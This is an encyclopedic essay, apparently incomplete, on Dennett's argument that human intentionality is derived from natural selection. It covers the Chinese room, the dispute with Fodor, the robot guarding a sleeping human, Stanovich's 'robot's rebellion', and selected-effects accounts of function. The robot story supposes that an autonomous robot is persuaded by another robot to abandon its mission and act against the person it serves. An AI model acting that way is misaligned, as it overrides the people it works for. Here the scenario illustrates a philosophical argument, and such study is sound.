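# Dennett's claim that human intentionality is derived from natural selection

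## What it means for a thought's content to be original or derived

Daniel Dennett (1942–2024) was an American philosopher who asked how a brain, a physical organ, can have thoughts about the world. Part of his answer was that these thoughts get their meaning from an outside source, as a shopping list does. The list stands for milk and eggs because somebody wrote it for that purpose. Dennett held that the writer's thoughts owe their meaning to the natural selection that shaped human brains. In this respect, he argued, people are like a robot whose engineers designed it to get around in the world. He first presented the argument in 1985 and was still restating it in 2013. Its critics include several of the best-known philosophers of mind of the period, some of whom share most of his other assumptions about science and the mind.

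### Intentionality and content

Intentionality is the philosophical term for aboutness, and it comes from a Latin verb for aiming or pointing. *Intentionality* (Dennett and Haugeland, 1987) introduces the idea by contrasting a belief, which can be about icebergs, with an iceberg, which is about nothing. *Intentionality: Natural and Artificial* (Allen, 2001) begins by distinguishing this sense from the everyday one, in which an intentional act is one done on purpose. The philosophical sense does not involve purpose. For example, someone who looks up and recognises a horse has done nothing deliberate, yet the recognition is about the horse.

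The content of a state is what it represents, such as "there is a horse". Content is more specific than the object a state concerns. Suppose Jones is the Mad Strangler, and a man who does not know this hopes Jones will marry his sister. It does not follow that he hopes the Mad Strangler will marry her. By contrast, anyone who sits next to Jones also sits next to the Mad Strangler, whatever anybody thinks. Content can also concern things that do not exist. Belief in Poseidon is different from belief in Santa Claus, although neither has a real object.

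A state with content can fail to match the world. For example, someone can see a cow and think "there is a horse". Any account of where content comes from has to allow for such mistakes, and much of the dispute between Dennett and his critics is about how to do so.

In the nineteenth century, the philosopher Franz Brentano claimed that all mental phenomena have intentionality and that no physical phenomenon could. If he was right, the mind cannot be the brain. Dennett and most of his opponents reject that conclusion, so they must explain how the states of a physical organ come to be about anything. Dennett thought this task came before any other. In *An Overview of my Work in Philosophy*, he puts content ahead of consciousness because he regards content as more fundamental, and he builds his theory of consciousness on it.

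### Borrowed meaning and the machine that answers questions

A thing has derived intentionality, or aboutness, if it is about something only because something else with aboutness made it so or uses it that way. The standard example is a paper shopping list. The ink is connected with milk only through the shopper who wrote the word and will read it in the shop. Dennett and Haugeland give the example of a sentence about Napoleon's exile to Elba, which concerns Napoleon because people who have beliefs about him use those marks to communicate. Ambiguous sentences make this dependence clear. W. V. O. Quine's example, "Our mothers bore us", may be a complaint about dull parents or a remark about birth. Inspecting the marks will not settle which, and the natural course is to ask the writer.

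Original intentionality is aboutness that does not derive from any other source. If a shopping list gets its meaning from the shopper's thoughts, the chain of derivation has to end somewhere, and it seems to end with those thoughts. A person who shuts her eyes and thinks of her mother does not seem to need an interpreter to make the thought about her mother. On this view, minds are the source of all meaning, and books, maps and pictures get their meaning from minds. The philosopher John Searle, a persistent opponent of Dennett, calls the aboutness of minds "intrinsic".

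Dennett and Haugeland extend the intuition to machines in steps. A printed encyclopedia contains information about thousands of things, but only as a device that people designed and use. If all its text were put into a computer and its index turned into a program that answers typed questions, a naive user might take the machine for a person. It would still be a tool, and its answers would be about things only through its users' practices. Its one goal, to answer correctly, would be a goal that people gave it. A chess computer goes further, since it has the goal of beating its human opponent, it hides its plans, and some of its internal states track the position of the pieces. Most people will say that its aboutness, too, is derived from its designers and players.

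This sequence is persuasive, and many have concluded from it that no artefact could have the kind of intentionality that people have. Dennett and Haugeland rightly remark that the sequence is not really an argument. It consists of verdicts on individual machines, with no reason given why the verdict must be the same for every machine that anyone could build.

Dennett uses the shopping list to argue that a memory's content can be derived too. If the shopper memorises the list and leaves the paper at home, he argues, the remembered list means what it does because of the part it plays in her larger purposes, just as the paper list did, and it has no better claim to original intentionality. A believer in original intentionality can accept this and reply that the remembered list may borrow its content from the shopper's other states, such as her wish for milk, which have theirs originally. To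 answer this reply, Dennett has to explain how the whole system of wishes, memories and perceptions came to have its purposes, and for that he turns to natural selection.

### What was at stake for computers

In 1980, Searle used the distinction in his Chinese room thought experiment to challenge claims that computers understand. A person who knows no Chinese sits in a room with a rule book, matches incoming Chinese characters to outgoing ones by shape alone, and produces answers that satisfy the Chinese speakers outside. The person understands none of it, and Searle concluded that a computer running a program need not understand anything either, since it too only manipulates shapes by rule.

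According to Allen, Searle holds that even if a program could pass the Turing test by conversing as convincingly as a human, talk of the computer's beliefs would be at best a metaphor that draws on the intentionality of its users. Fred Dretske, a philosopher who tried to explain content in terms of information, cited Searle's critique with approval in a 1985 lecture and said that even the most sophisticated computers of the day lacked something essential to a rational agent.

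A defender of thinking machines can answer the objection that a machine's meanings all come from its makers and users in two ways. One is to deny it, for instance because the machine learns some meanings for itself. The other is to grant that the machine's meanings are derived but argue that human meanings are too, so being derived cannot disqualify the machine. Dennett gave the second answer. He could hardly object to granting that a machine's meanings are derived, since Allen notes that he had argued in 1969 that the intentionality of computers is derived.

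Dennett's claim draws on two older ideas. One is his account of how people predict behaviour. They can work from the laws of physics, which is safe but slow. They can assume that a thing will do what it was designed to do, as everyone does who sets an alarm clock. Or they can adopt what Dennett called the intentional stance, which means treating the thing as a rational agent, working out which beliefs and desires it ought to have in its situation, and predicting that it will act on them. This last method is almost indispensable against a chess computer. A player who knows nothing about the program can list the legal moves, ask which would best serve an opponent who wants to win, and expect one of those. The method works whether or not the machine "really" wants anything. *Dennett's Ark*, a review of his 1987 book *The Intentional Stance* in the London Review of Books, describes people doing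 the same in daily life when they treat other living beings much as they treat their next-door neighbours.

The other idea came from biology. In *The Selfish Gene* (1976), Richard Dawkins described organisms as survival machines, vehicles that natural selection has built to preserve the genes inside them. Genes that produced better vehicles left more copies, and over many generations the vehicles acquired eyes, limbs and brains. Dennett reasoned that if a human body is a survival machine, the brain is part of its equipment, and one can ask what each brain state is for. In Allen's rough summary, the resulting argument is that nobody can say what mental states are about without knowing what they are for in evolutionary terms. He adds that Dennett owed much here to the philosopher Ruth Millikan, whose 1984 book based content on biological function.

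### The exchange with Fodor and the two camps

Dennett had assumed that Jerry Fodor, who held that thinking is computation over an inner language of symbols, agreed with him, against Searle, that human minds have no special underived kind of meaning. He had assumed this although Fodor was a critic of artificial intelligence. In *Darwin's Dangerous Idea* (1995), Dennett recalls a debate at Tufts University in March 1978 in which Fodor and the linguist Noam Chomsky attacked the field, while two of its researchers, Roger Schank and Terry Winograd, defended it.

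In the autumn of 1985, Dennett and Fodor were discussing Fodor's draft chapter on how a mental state can misrepresent. Dennett proposed starting with the simplest case he could think of, a vending machine that accepts a worthless slug as a coin. He recalls in *Evolution, Error, and Intentionality* (1987) that Fodor immediately dismissed the case as irrelevant and said that Searle was right about artefacts: "They don't have any intrinsic or original intentionality – only derived intentionality." Dennett thought the remark exposed a disagreement that years of argument over other matters had hidden. He had offered the machine as a simple model of the mind, but Fodor thought it could not be a model at all, because a coin-tester's mistakes are mistakes only by its owners' standards.

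Dennett then divided philosophers into two camps, which he thought disagreed about whether a person's state always has one real meaning, independent of any interpreter. He listed Searle, Fodor and Dretske as believers in original intentionality, along with Tyler Burge, who had argued that the content of a person's thoughts depends partly on their surroundings, and Saul Kripke, who had written on what makes it true that someone means addition by "plus". He placed himself in the opposing camp with Millikan, Haugeland, Donald Davidson and Richard Rorty, and named Quine and Wilfrid Sellars as predecessors. He also claimed that almost everyone in artificial intelligence was on his side.

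In 1986 Dennett circulated a draft that deliberately exaggerated the disagreement between the two sides, hoping to provoke replies. John McCarthy, a founder of artificial intelligence research, replied in a letter whose file is dated 24 December 1986. McCarthy (1986) credited Dennett with having understood the difference between their side and Searle's, but asked who had coined "derived intentionality", because he had never heard the phrase. So at least one leading member of the field Searle was attacking had not thought of the issue in these terms. McCarthy also objected that artefacts open to more than one intentional interpretation are rare, and that Dennett's examples of them were misleading.

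There are other reasons to be cautious about dividing philosophers into two camps. Jonathan Bennett, a philosopher broadly sympathetic to Dennett, complains in *Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally* that Dennett is "multiplying opponents beyond necessity". His example is Quine's thesis that meaning is indeterminate. Bennett thinks the thesis has almost nothing to do with Dennett's serious interests, and that by adopting it Dennett takes on all of Quine's critics as well. Philosophers in the same camp also had different reasons for their views, so an objection that defeats one of them may not affect the others. Dretske and Fodor wanted to explain content in terms that natural science could accept, and they looked to the causal and informational links between states and things. Searle relied on what he took to be plain facts about conscious minds.

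### The texts and the thesis

Dennett's argument slightly predates his exchange with Fodor. In April 1985 he gave a talk in Turin that included an early version of the robot thought experiment on which the argument rests. The talk was published in 1990 as "The Myth of Original Intentionality". "Evolution, Error, and Intentionality" states the argument most fully. It appeared in 1987 as a chapter of *The Intentional Stance* and again in 1990 in a sourcebook on the foundations of artificial intelligence. The two papers share some passages almost word for word, so criticism of one usually applies to the other. Dennett restated the argument for wider audiences in *Darwin's Dangerous Idea*, *Kinds of Minds* (1996), and *Intuition Pumps and Other Tools for Thinking* (2013).

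Dennett argues that human thoughts are about things only because natural selection built human brains to do certain jobs, just as a robot's states are about things only because engineers built the robot to do certain jobs.

Dennett's claim is compatible with people having thoughts about things. A shopping list really is a list of groceries, even though it is one only because of a shopper. Dennett likewise accepts that human intentionality is real but insists that it is derived. Readers have had some reason to suspect him of a stronger view. Fodor and Lepore, in *Is Intentional Ascription Intrinsically Normative?*, quote a passage from the end of his 1987 book in which he sketches a consensus he saw emerging among like-minded philosophers. On that view, there are strictly speaking no beliefs or desires, although talk of them is indispensable in practice. That is a separate and more radical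 claim. A philosopher can hold that beliefs fully exist and that their content derives from natural selection, and the comparison with the robot depends only on the claim about derivation.

It is also unclear exactly what Dennett meant to conclude. In *Defending Non-Derived Content*, Adams and Aizawa (2006) find four claims in the Turin paper: that humans lack original intentionality, that they have only derived intentionality, that there is no distinction between the two kinds, and that nothing has original intentionality. They argue that Dennett establishes none of these for the contents of thoughts. The second and third claims conflict, since nobody can have only derived intentionality if the two kinds do not differ. The fourth goes beyond the 1987 chapter, where Dennett allows that if anything has original intentionality, natural selection does. His comparison between people and robots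 requires only the claim that human intentionality is derived.

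## The robot built to protect a sleeping human

Dennett uses a story about an engineering problem to support the claim that human intentionality is derived. The two fullest versions, from 1987 and 1995, differ in a few details, some of which affect what the story can prove.

### Four centuries of protection

A woman wants to see the twenty-fifth century. The only way to keep her body alive that long is in a capsule that will cool it almost to absolute zero and wake her in 2401. The capsule needs energy and protection for more than four hundred years. Her children and grandchildren will die long before then, and she would be unwise to count on the goodwill of more distant descendants. She therefore has to build something that can look after the capsule by itself.

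The woman could find a site with plenty of water and sunlight and build a fixed installation there. Its main drawback is that it could not move if somebody decided to build a motorway through the site. A more expensive plan is to put the capsule inside a giant robot that can detect danger early, move away from it and look for new sources of energy. Dennett points out that both strategies exist in nature, since plants stay where they are and animals move. She chooses the robot.

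Once the human is asleep, she cannot steer the robot. Dennett compares her to the engineers in Houston who had to give the Viking spacecraft some autonomy because it would be so far away. The robot will need some kind of vision, a way to monitor its own condition, and the ability to make new plans when circumstances change. It should be able to make only the distinctions it will probably need, because each additional one requires extra resources.

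Dennett puts words such as "know" and "recognise" in quotation marks when he applies them to the robot, to avoid assuming from the start that it has a mind. In 1995 he takes the same care over "choice", saying explicitly that he does not want the word to imply free will or consciousness. He means only a point at which a program follows one branch or another depending on a test of the data it has, and any computer program contains such points. A well-designed robot will tend to follow the branch most likely to serve the sleeper.

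Other people may build robots of their own. In Dennett's later version, they do so because there is firm evidence that travellers from another galaxy will arrive in 2401, and many people want to be there to meet them. The robots will then compete for energy, and some cheap ones may survive by exploiting the expensive ones. The sleeper's robot has to estimate when an alliance is worth the risk and which partners will keep their promises. It has no foolproof way to do this and little time to calculate, so it must gamble, as a chess player does when the clock is running.

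The robot's ultimate goal is to keep the sleeper alive until 2401. It uses that goal and its own assessment of its situation to work out secondary goals that she could not have predicted. Some of these may occupy it for a century, and some may be mistakes. Another robot might persuade it to put a different cause ahead of its original mission, and it might then act against the sleeper's interests or destroy itself.

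In 1987 Dennett adds that a robot capable of all this would have to keep track of its own internal workings. It could report on its states and comment on what they mean, and he thinks these reports would probably be the best evidence of that meaning anyone could easily get. He also expects the robot to do well in a Turing test. The vending machine that Fodor dismissed can do none of this, but anyone who agrees with Fodor about artefacts must apply the same verdict to the robot.

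### The argument in four steps

The argument that Dennett builds on the story can be set out as follows:

1. No artefact, however sophisticated, has more than derived intentionality.
2. Human beings, like the robot, are products of a design process that primarily benefits something else. The robot's design benefits the sleeper, and ours benefits our genes.
3. No difference between the robot and a human being affects whether their intentionality is derived.
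4. Therefore human intentionality is derived too.

In 1995 Dennett called the story a *reductio ad absurdum*, an argument that adopts an opponent's assumption to show that it leads to a conclusion the opponent cannot accept. The assumption, which he named "client centrism", is that the sleeper is the source of everything her robot means, however far its projects drift from hers. But if Dawkins is right, the sleeper is herself a survival machine for her genes. If being a survival machine for something else rules out original intentionality, she has none to pass on to the robot.

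The second premise rests on biology. In *Postscript, 1994*, Dennett (1994) recalls his surprise that philosophers dismissed it as too radical to take seriously. He writes that nobody disputes that human bodies come from a design process that tracks, in the first instance, the "interests" of genes, meaning whatever leads to more copies of them. Biologists disagree only about how important this fact is. He attributed the philosophers' reaction to a naive anti-Darwinism in the humanities and decided to write *Darwin's Dangerous Idea* to correct it. This is a fair defence of the second premise. However, a philosopher can accept all of the biology and still doubt that it determines what anybody's thoughts are about, which is a doubt about the third premise.

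Dennett supports the third premise mainly by giving the robot so many human capacities that it becomes hard to say what is missing. The robot's case still differs from ours in two ways. The first concerns who does the designing. The sleeper both commissions the robot and benefits from it, whereas genes only benefit. Dennett says in 1987 that genes are too stupid to design anything, and that natural selection, which has no foresight, does the designing. In the human case, then, the sleeper's role is split between genes and natural selection.

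The other difference is consciousness. Dennett leaves it out of the story, so he does not have to show that a robot could be conscious. But Searle, who ties original intentionality to conscious minds, can then reject the third premise by citing consciousness as the relevant difference. If Dennett made the robot conscious, an opponent could instead reject the first premise and say that this particular robot does have original intentionality. Both replies are consistent, but an opponent can no longer say that the robot's meanings are borrowed simply because it was made to serve somebody else's ends, since in Dawkins's sense the same is true of people.

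### How the 1995 version deals with ways out

In *Darwin's Dangerous Idea*, the robot story follows another thought experiment, about two black boxes joined by a wire. Pressing one button on box A makes a red light flash on box B, and pressing another makes a green light flash. Each press sends a string of ten thousand bits along the wire, almost never the same string twice. Scientists can trace every step inside both boxes but cannot find anything that all the "red" strings have in common.

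The two builders eventually explain that each box contains a computer with a large store of facts about the world. One button makes box A send an English sentence that is true according to its store, and the other makes it send a false one. Box B checks the sentence against its own store and flashes red for true or green for false. Dennett concludes that nobody can explain the regularity without treating the strings as sentences about the world.

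In "Blocking the Exits", Dennett defends this conclusion against people who would avoid it. He stresses that the boxes need not be conscious or able to think, since they are only automated encyclopedias. He gave them different internal languages so that no simple match between their codes could explain the regularity. Some readers may object that competent scientists would have recognised the standard computer code for English letters, so he suggests sending the boxes to Mars, where nobody knows that code.

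A critic can also object that the strings have meaning only because the two builders put it there. Dennett says he could have filled the boxes with robots that had spent long lives collecting facts for themselves, but kept the story simple to avoid a dispute about whether the boxes were really thinking. He takes up that dispute in the next section, "Safe Passage to the Future", where he tells the story of the robot and the sleeper.

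Dennett observes that Searle and Fodor do not claim such a robot is impossible, and would deny only that its intentionality was real, however well it managed its affairs. He thinks this distinction is too fine to be worth defending, and he urges them to give up their objection in principle to "strong AI", Searle's term for the view that a suitably programmed computer would have a mind. This appeal to the robot's success is unlikely to persuade them by itself, because they already accept that the robot might behave as described. The comparison with genes is a stronger challenge, because it uses their own reason for discounting the robot's intentionality to discount people's.

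### Whether both are derived or both are original

The second and third premises together imply that humans and the robot have the same kind of intentionality, but they do not settle whether it is original or derived. Someone who is sure that artefacts have only derived intentionality will conclude that humans do too, while someone equally sure that human thoughts have original intentionality will conclude that the robot's states also have it and that the first premise is false. Someone could also abandon the distinction on the grounds that it is pointless if it cannot separate a person from a machine.

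Dennett's writings contain support for all of these. In 1987 he concludes that human intentionality is derived in just the same way as that of robots, books and maps. In *Defending Non-Derived Content*, Adams and Aizawa attribute several claims to his 1990 Turin paper, including the denial of any distinction. In 1995 he invites readers who dislike the thought that their own intentionality is derived to "consider jumping the other way". They can grant that a sufficiently sophisticated artefact has real intentionality, because of its rich connections with its surroundings and its skill at protecting and controlling itself. Dennett recommends this course.

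The 1995 recommendation is only a small change in Dennett's position. He calls the robot's intentionality "real", but in the same passage he still describes our genes as the original source of our intentionality, so he has not withdrawn the claim that ours is derived. Earlier in the chapter, he treated "real" and "original" as equivalent when stating his opponents' assumption, but his own position separates them. He holds that people and sophisticated robots both have intentionality that came from something else and is fully real, as he had already held for people in 1987.

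This is the most plausible reading of the texts taken together. It also explains the apparent denial of the distinction. If a derived meaning can be as real as any other, calling it derived describes its origin without implying that it is a mere imitation. But this makes the conclusion less startling than it first seems, because most of Dennett's opponents already believe that human minds have an evolutionary history. To go beyond what they accept, he has to show that our thoughts depend on natural selection for their content, in something like the way a shopping list depends on the shopper.

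### Human goals and the interests of genes

The sleeper's robot may end up with projects that do her no good. Dennett thinks that people can likewise have projects that do their genes no good. He wrote in 1987 that preserving our genes is the original reason we exist, but that we can learn to ignore it and decide for ourselves what matters most, using the intelligence our genes installed in us. Contraception is the standard example. Sexual desire evolved because it led to offspring, and couples who use contraception satisfy the desire while preventing that result.

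The cognitive scientist Keith Stanovich's book *The Robot's Rebellion* (2004) centers on this conflict. Stanovich deliberately adopts Dawkins's unflattering description of people as robots that carry genes. The philosopher David Hull and others prefer to call organisms "interactors", because Dawkins's word "vehicle" makes them sound passive. Stanovich agrees that "interactor" is more accurate, but he keeps "vehicle" because he wants to disturb readers enough to change how they think.

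He also attacks the comforting idea that genes exist so that people can make copies of themselves. Parents pass on a random half of their genes, and by the fifth generation a descendant shares only about one thirty-second of them. Having children therefore copies some of a parent's genes rather than the parent. A person's wishes and the interests of her genes are directed at different things, even when both lead to the same act, such as having a child.

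Stanovich therefore uses two standards of rational action. According to a review in Prospect, an action is evolutionarily rational if it serves the genes and instrumentally rational if it achieves the person's own goals. The same action often meets both standards, since genes usually benefit if the body that carries them survives long enough to raise offspring. One reason an action may meet only one standard is that people now live in a very different environment from the one in which their dispositions evolved.

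Stanovich connects the two standards with two kinds of mental process. Much of what the brain does is automatic, and he calls these processes the autonomous set of systems. They usually serve people by serving their genes, but according to Metapsychology's review of *The Robot's Rebellion*, he holds that they favour the genes when the two conflict. People also have a slower, general-purpose analytic system, which evolved because some problems were too complex for fixed responses. It lets them notice when an automatic response is pushing them towards something they do not want on reflection.

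This explanation closely matches the reasoning of the sleeper, who gave her robot the power to plan because she could not foresee what it would meet. Stanovich compares genetic control to a leash. Genes can keep a bacterium on a short leash by fixing what it does in each circumstance, but a long-lived animal in a changeable world needs a longer one. The flexibility that makes the robot useful to the sleeper, and the animal useful to its genes, also lets them pursue other ends.

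Stanovich uses the "robot's rebellion" of his title to mean the evolutionary insights and reforms in thinking that would let people go beyond the interests of their genes and set their own goals. He believes that humans are the only survival machines that have ever contemplated this, but he does not think it happens automatically. He warns that people who fail to understand their origins risk remaining passive conduits for their genes' interests. While Stanovich's claim is about whose goals people pursue, Dennett's argument is about what their thoughts mean. It applies equally to people who never rebel, since someone who follows every impulse can still think that she sees a horse.

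### Whether rebellion makes a goal one's own

The fact that the robot turns against the sleeper does not by itself show that its goals are its own. A faulty thermostat that overheats a house frustrates its owner, but it has no aim that conflicts with hers. Unexpected behaviour may not be enough either. *Machine Intentions* sets out an argument that a machine's agency is at most derived from its designer's, even if its behaviour sometimes surprises the designer. A goal also doesn't have to conflict with the designer's to be the robot's own. If one robot reconsiders its mission and abandons it while another reconsiders and stays loyal, both have the same claim to their goals.

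In 1995 Dennett suggests a better reason for saying that the robot's goals are its own. The robot has become a centre of self-control by meeting problems during its own "lifetime" and more or less solving them. He contrasts it with simpler survival machines such as plants, whose behaviour we can explain entirely by treating them as devices for preserving what they carry. The same approach fails with a robot that has joined another robot's cause. An observer who knows only what the sleeper wanted cannot predict what the robot will do next, and has to ask what it is now trying to achieve.

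The robot can own its new goals even if they come from the sleeper. A critic could object that they do come from her, and Dennett agrees that every preference the robot will ever have descends from the ones she gave it. But people also acquire many of their values from parents and teachers, and we do not usually say that those values belong to the parents and teachers.

Even if the robot's goals are its own, the contents of its states might not be. A spy who changes sides might keep using his first employer's codebook. His aims are now his own, but each code word still means what that employer decided it would mean. A rebellious robot may likewise go on using detectors that its engineers built to find energy sources, and those detectors may still represent energy sources because of what the engineers intended. Couples who use contraception also rely on eyes and brains that natural selection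 shaped. Rebellion therefore does not refute Dennett's claim that human intentionality is derived. To refute it in this way, a critic would have to show that a system can give its states new contents through its own activity, as Dretske thought it could by learning. Dennett has to show that natural selection, which has no intentions, can determine what the states of human eyes and brains represent, as the engineers did for the robot's detectors.

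## How natural selection could be a source of purposes

The engineers who built the sleeper's robot knew what they wanted its detectors to do, but evolution involves nobody with such knowledge. Dennett raised this difficulty himself in 1987, just after tracing human intentionality back to our "selfish" genes. The selfishness of genes is a standard example of what Searle calls as-if intentionality, in which people attribute aims or beliefs to things that have none, as when they say that water wants to run downhill. If our thoughts get their meaning from genes, and genes only behave as if they wanted something, then literal meaning seems to rest on a metaphor.

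### Reasons that nobody thought of

Dennett's reply relies on natural selection, which produces the designs that benefit genes. His central claim is that natural selection can favour a design for one reason and not another, even though it has no foresight. Hearts both pump blood and beat rhythmically, for example, but they spread because they were good at circulating blood. Dennett grants that the rhythm might have been the reason in different circumstances. Nobody had to represent the choice or its reason, even unconsciously.

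Dennett calls a reason of this kind a free-floating rationale, meaning a reason why a trait exists that no one ever represented. His example is the cuckoo chick. Cuckoos lay their eggs in other birds' nests, and a newly hatched cuckoo first looks for other eggs and tries to roll them over the edge. Those eggs would have produced rivals for its adoptive parents' attention. The chick surely doesn't know this, and neither do its parents. But the reason existed before any biologist worked it out, because chicks that got rid of their rivals were more likely to survive and reproduce.

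Dennett thinks such a reason can also belong to the animal, to a greater or lesser degree. He contrasts the cuckoo with a cold-blooded human murderer, who knows exactly what he is doing and why. Many animals presumably fall in between. For instance, a chick that left the other eggs alone whenever food was plentiful would respond to more of what makes the behaviour useful than a chick that pushes out anything egg-shaped.

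Selection also looks cleverer than it is, because we don't see its failures. Evolution may well have produced all the stupid designs along with the good ones, but the stupid ones died out and left what looks like an unbroken run of successes. Dennett compares this to a trick in which a dishonest tipster writes to 1,024 people before a match, telling half of them that one side will win and half that the other will. He then writes again only to those who received the correct prediction. After ten matches, one person has seen ten correct predictions in a row and may take him for a genius. The comparison explains why organisms look planned, but it is imperfect in a way that helps Dennett, because hearts succeeded by pumping blood and go on succeeding for the same reason, whereas the tipster's record is pure luck and will not continue.

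Dennett returned to this theme in *Darwin's "strange inversion of reasoning"* (2009). The title comes from a critic who complained in 1868 that, according to Darwin, one could make a perfect machine without knowing how. Dennett accepts the description and pairs it with Alan Turing's discovery that a machine can calculate perfectly without knowing what arithmetic is.

### Where the chain of derivation ends

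If a shopper's thoughts, like her list, get their content from something else, then that source's content also needs explaining, and so on without end. A designer with foresight would not stop the regress, because the designer's plans would also be about something. Dennett thinks natural selection can stop it because it contains no plans or thoughts whose content needs explaining. He quotes Millikan's remark that the purposing at the root has to be "unexpressed purposing".

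This is the right kind of answer, because an explanation of content that starts from something that already has content leaves out the hardest part. Dennett weakens the point in a note on Jonathan Schull's proposal to treat whole species as intelligent. He allows that in one sense there may be representation in natural selection after all, since parts of a species could be said to try out designs and report their "verdicts" to the gene pool. Taken literally, that would restart the regress, because something would have to make each verdict a verdict about a particular design.

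Dennett is also inconsistent about the original source of intentionality. He mocks the doctrine of original intentionality by saying that it makes people "Unmeant Meaners", like Aristotle's God, who moves everything else but is himself unmoved. At the end of the robot story, he says that the genes are the Unmeant Meaners. Later in the same chapter he says that the source is natural selection, and in 1995 he again wrote of genes as the source.

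Dennett's conclusion that human intentionality is derived could rest on either the interests of genes or natural selection, but the choice between them matters a great deal to any account of what particular thoughts mean. All adaptations serve genes in the same way, by helping to produce more copies of them, so the interests of genes cannot explain why hearts and eyes have different purposes. The history of selection can, because hearts and eyes spread as a result of different effects. Natural selection is therefore the better candidate. But if it is the source, it is unimportant that our bodies primarily benefit our genes, which Dennett stressed in comparing us with the robot, because creatures that selection had shaped entirely for their own good would also have derived intentionality.

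### Selection of and selection for

All this depends on a real difference between favouring hearts for their pumping and favouring them for their sound. In 1984 the philosopher Elliott Sober explained the difference with a child's toy, which he describes again in *Natural Selection, Causality, and Laws* (2010). The toy is a closed container of balls, divided into levels by disks with holes that get smaller towards the bottom. The red balls are the largest, the yellow ones are smaller and the green ones are the smallest. When all the balls start at the top and someone shakes the toy, the red balls stay there, the yellow ones stop in the middle, and only the green ones reach the bottom.

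The balls that reach the bottom of the toy are both green and small, so Sober says there was selection *of* green balls and *of* small ones. But they got through because they were small, and would have done so whatever their colour, so there was selection *for* being small and none *for* being green.

Sober defines the biological notion causally too. There is selection for a trait in a population if and only if having the trait causes organisms there to reproduce more successfully. To find out whether there is selection for pumping or for thumping, one can ask how animals would fare if their hearts pumped silently, or if they thumped without pumping. The answer depends on what hearts do to bodies, not on anybody's intentions. Fodor later denied, however, that selection could distinguish between two traits that always occur together.

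The toy depends on a person's purpose, because somebody has to decide that reaching the bottom counts as success. Sober says he could equally have made staying at the top the goal, and then there would have been selection for being large. He thinks natural selection needs no such decision, because it always favours traits that improve survival and reproduction.

The toy is misleading in one respect, because it works by holding some balls back and selection need not hold anything back. Luque (2016), in *From Toys to Games*, imagines ten healthy birds that arrive on an island with abundant food. One pair can metabolise food twice as fast as the rest, which leaves them more time to breed. All the birds have offspring, and no variant disappears for many generations, but the fast pair's genes spread more quickly. Luque also devised a computer game in which each blue ball adds two copies of itself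 in every generation and each red ball adds one. Starting from one of each, the sixth generation has 243 blue balls and 32 red ones, with none lost along the way. Dennett's picture of stupid designs vanishing from view fits the toy better than the island, but his argument does not need it. The argument requires only that a trait spreads because of some of its effects and not others, which is true in both cases.

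### Functions and how they can fail

On the selected-effects view, a trait's function, or what it is for, is the effect for which selection favoured it in earlier organisms. *Function and Teleology* compares hearts with windscreen wipers. Manufacturers put wipers on cars to remove water, and selection favoured hearts because they pump blood. In both cases, something the part does explains why it is there. Noses are excellent at holding up spectacles, but they did not spread for that reason, so holding up spectacles is not their function.

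Because the definition refers to the past, a diseased heart that cannot pump still has the function of pumping. Dennett needs a notion of function that allows for this kind of failure. If a state has the function of indicating horses, one can say that it has failed when somebody mistakes a cow for a horse. Philosophers call accounts that use functions in this way teleological. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content*, these accounts make the content of a mental representation depend at least partly on functions, such as those of the systems that produce or use the representation. Most of their defenders take these functions to be the effects for which natural selection, or a similar process, favoured the items that have them.

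Explaining functions by past selection also creates a problem for new traits. Sober considered the first Stegosaurus to have fins on its back, the result of a mutation. The fins may have kept the animal cool, but selection had not yet favoured fins for anything. In a passage that Dennett quotes, Sober prefers to say that the fins were not an adaptation in that first animal but became one in later animals. By the same reasoning, a new kind of detector has no function in the first animal to possess it, however well it works. If content depends on function, the detector's states have no content either. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Notions in Biology* reports that some theorists look instead at what a trait is now disposed to do. That avoids the problem but makes the history of selection less important than Dennett's comparison with the engineers requires.

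### The substitution test and the enzyme that corrects errors

Dennett thinks that natural selection resembles a mind in more than its results. He argues that explanations that appeal to selection share a logical peculiarity with reports of what people think.

Replacing a description of something with another description of the same thing leaves most sentences true, but it often makes reports of thoughts false. King George IV wondered whether Walter Scott was the author of the novel *Waverley*. Scott was the author, but the king was not wondering whether Scott was Scott. Many philosophers regard this failure of substitution as a mark of intentional language, and Dennett had defended that view since 1969.

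The philosopher Alexander Rosenberg applied the test to a biochemistry textbook by Lubert Stryer, which describes an enzyme that picks out the amino acid isoleucine from similar ones. In living cells, an error gets through only about once in 3,000 times, because a later editing step removes most of the wrong molecules. Stryer writes that the enzyme corrects its own errors, and he asks how it avoids breaking down the "desired" product. Rosenberg pointed out that such sentences allow substitution freely. If the enzyme removes an error, and the error is a certain molecule, then the enzyme removes that molecule. It does not recognise the error as an error, so by this test its "desires" are not real ones.

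Dennett agrees that the enzyme lacks this feature but finds it in the process that produced the enzyme. The editing step evolved because it removed errors. If the same molecules had been harmless, removing them would have brought no advantage. Replacing "errors" with another description of those molecules can therefore make the explanation false. Dennett concludes that although the enzyme does not know it is correcting errors, natural selection in a sense "recognised" them as errors.

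Sober's toy also passes this test, so passing it gives no further reason to compare natural selection with a mind. The toy's green balls are its small balls, but they fell because they were small, not because they were green, and nobody thinks that the toy recognises smallness. Causal explanations generally depend on how one describes the cause. The failure of substitution confirms that selection for a trait differs from selection of it, but this is compatible with Searle's view that evolution contains no purposes at all.

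Dennett also has an argument that does not rely on substitution. Biologists could describe every case of selection in purely mechanical terms, but the descriptions would be enormously long, full of irrelevant detail, and blind to the patterns that make prediction possible. He adds that anyone who says eyes are for seeing must accept that there was selection for seeing, and that a biologist who cannot accept this has to give up talking about functions altogether. Few biologists have done so. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that most writers think biology cannot do without notions of purpose, because they are important to its explanations.

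But usefulness alone does not show that the purposes are real. *Neo-Darwinists and Neo-Aristotelians* treats Dennett as an example of the view that talk of purposes is shorthand for causal descriptions too cumbersome to use every time. That fits much of what he writes about economy of description. Yet he also insisted in 1987 that the intentionality of natural selection is as real as ours and only harder to notice, because evolution is much slower and larger in scale. He needs this stronger claim to answer the worry that literal meaning would rest on a metaphor.

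### One kind of explanation or two

Dennett believed that explaining a trait by what it is for is the same kind of explanation as explaining an action by what somebody wanted. Jon Ringen and Jonathan Bennett challenged him on this in the journal *Behavioral and Brain Sciences*. In his reply, *Evolution, Teleology, Intentionality* (1993), Dennett describes the choice Ringen offered him. He could side with neo-Darwinians, who use the mechanism of selection to reduce purposes to something else or eliminate them, or with Bennett, whom Ringen took to believe in real and irreducible purposes, as Aristotle did.

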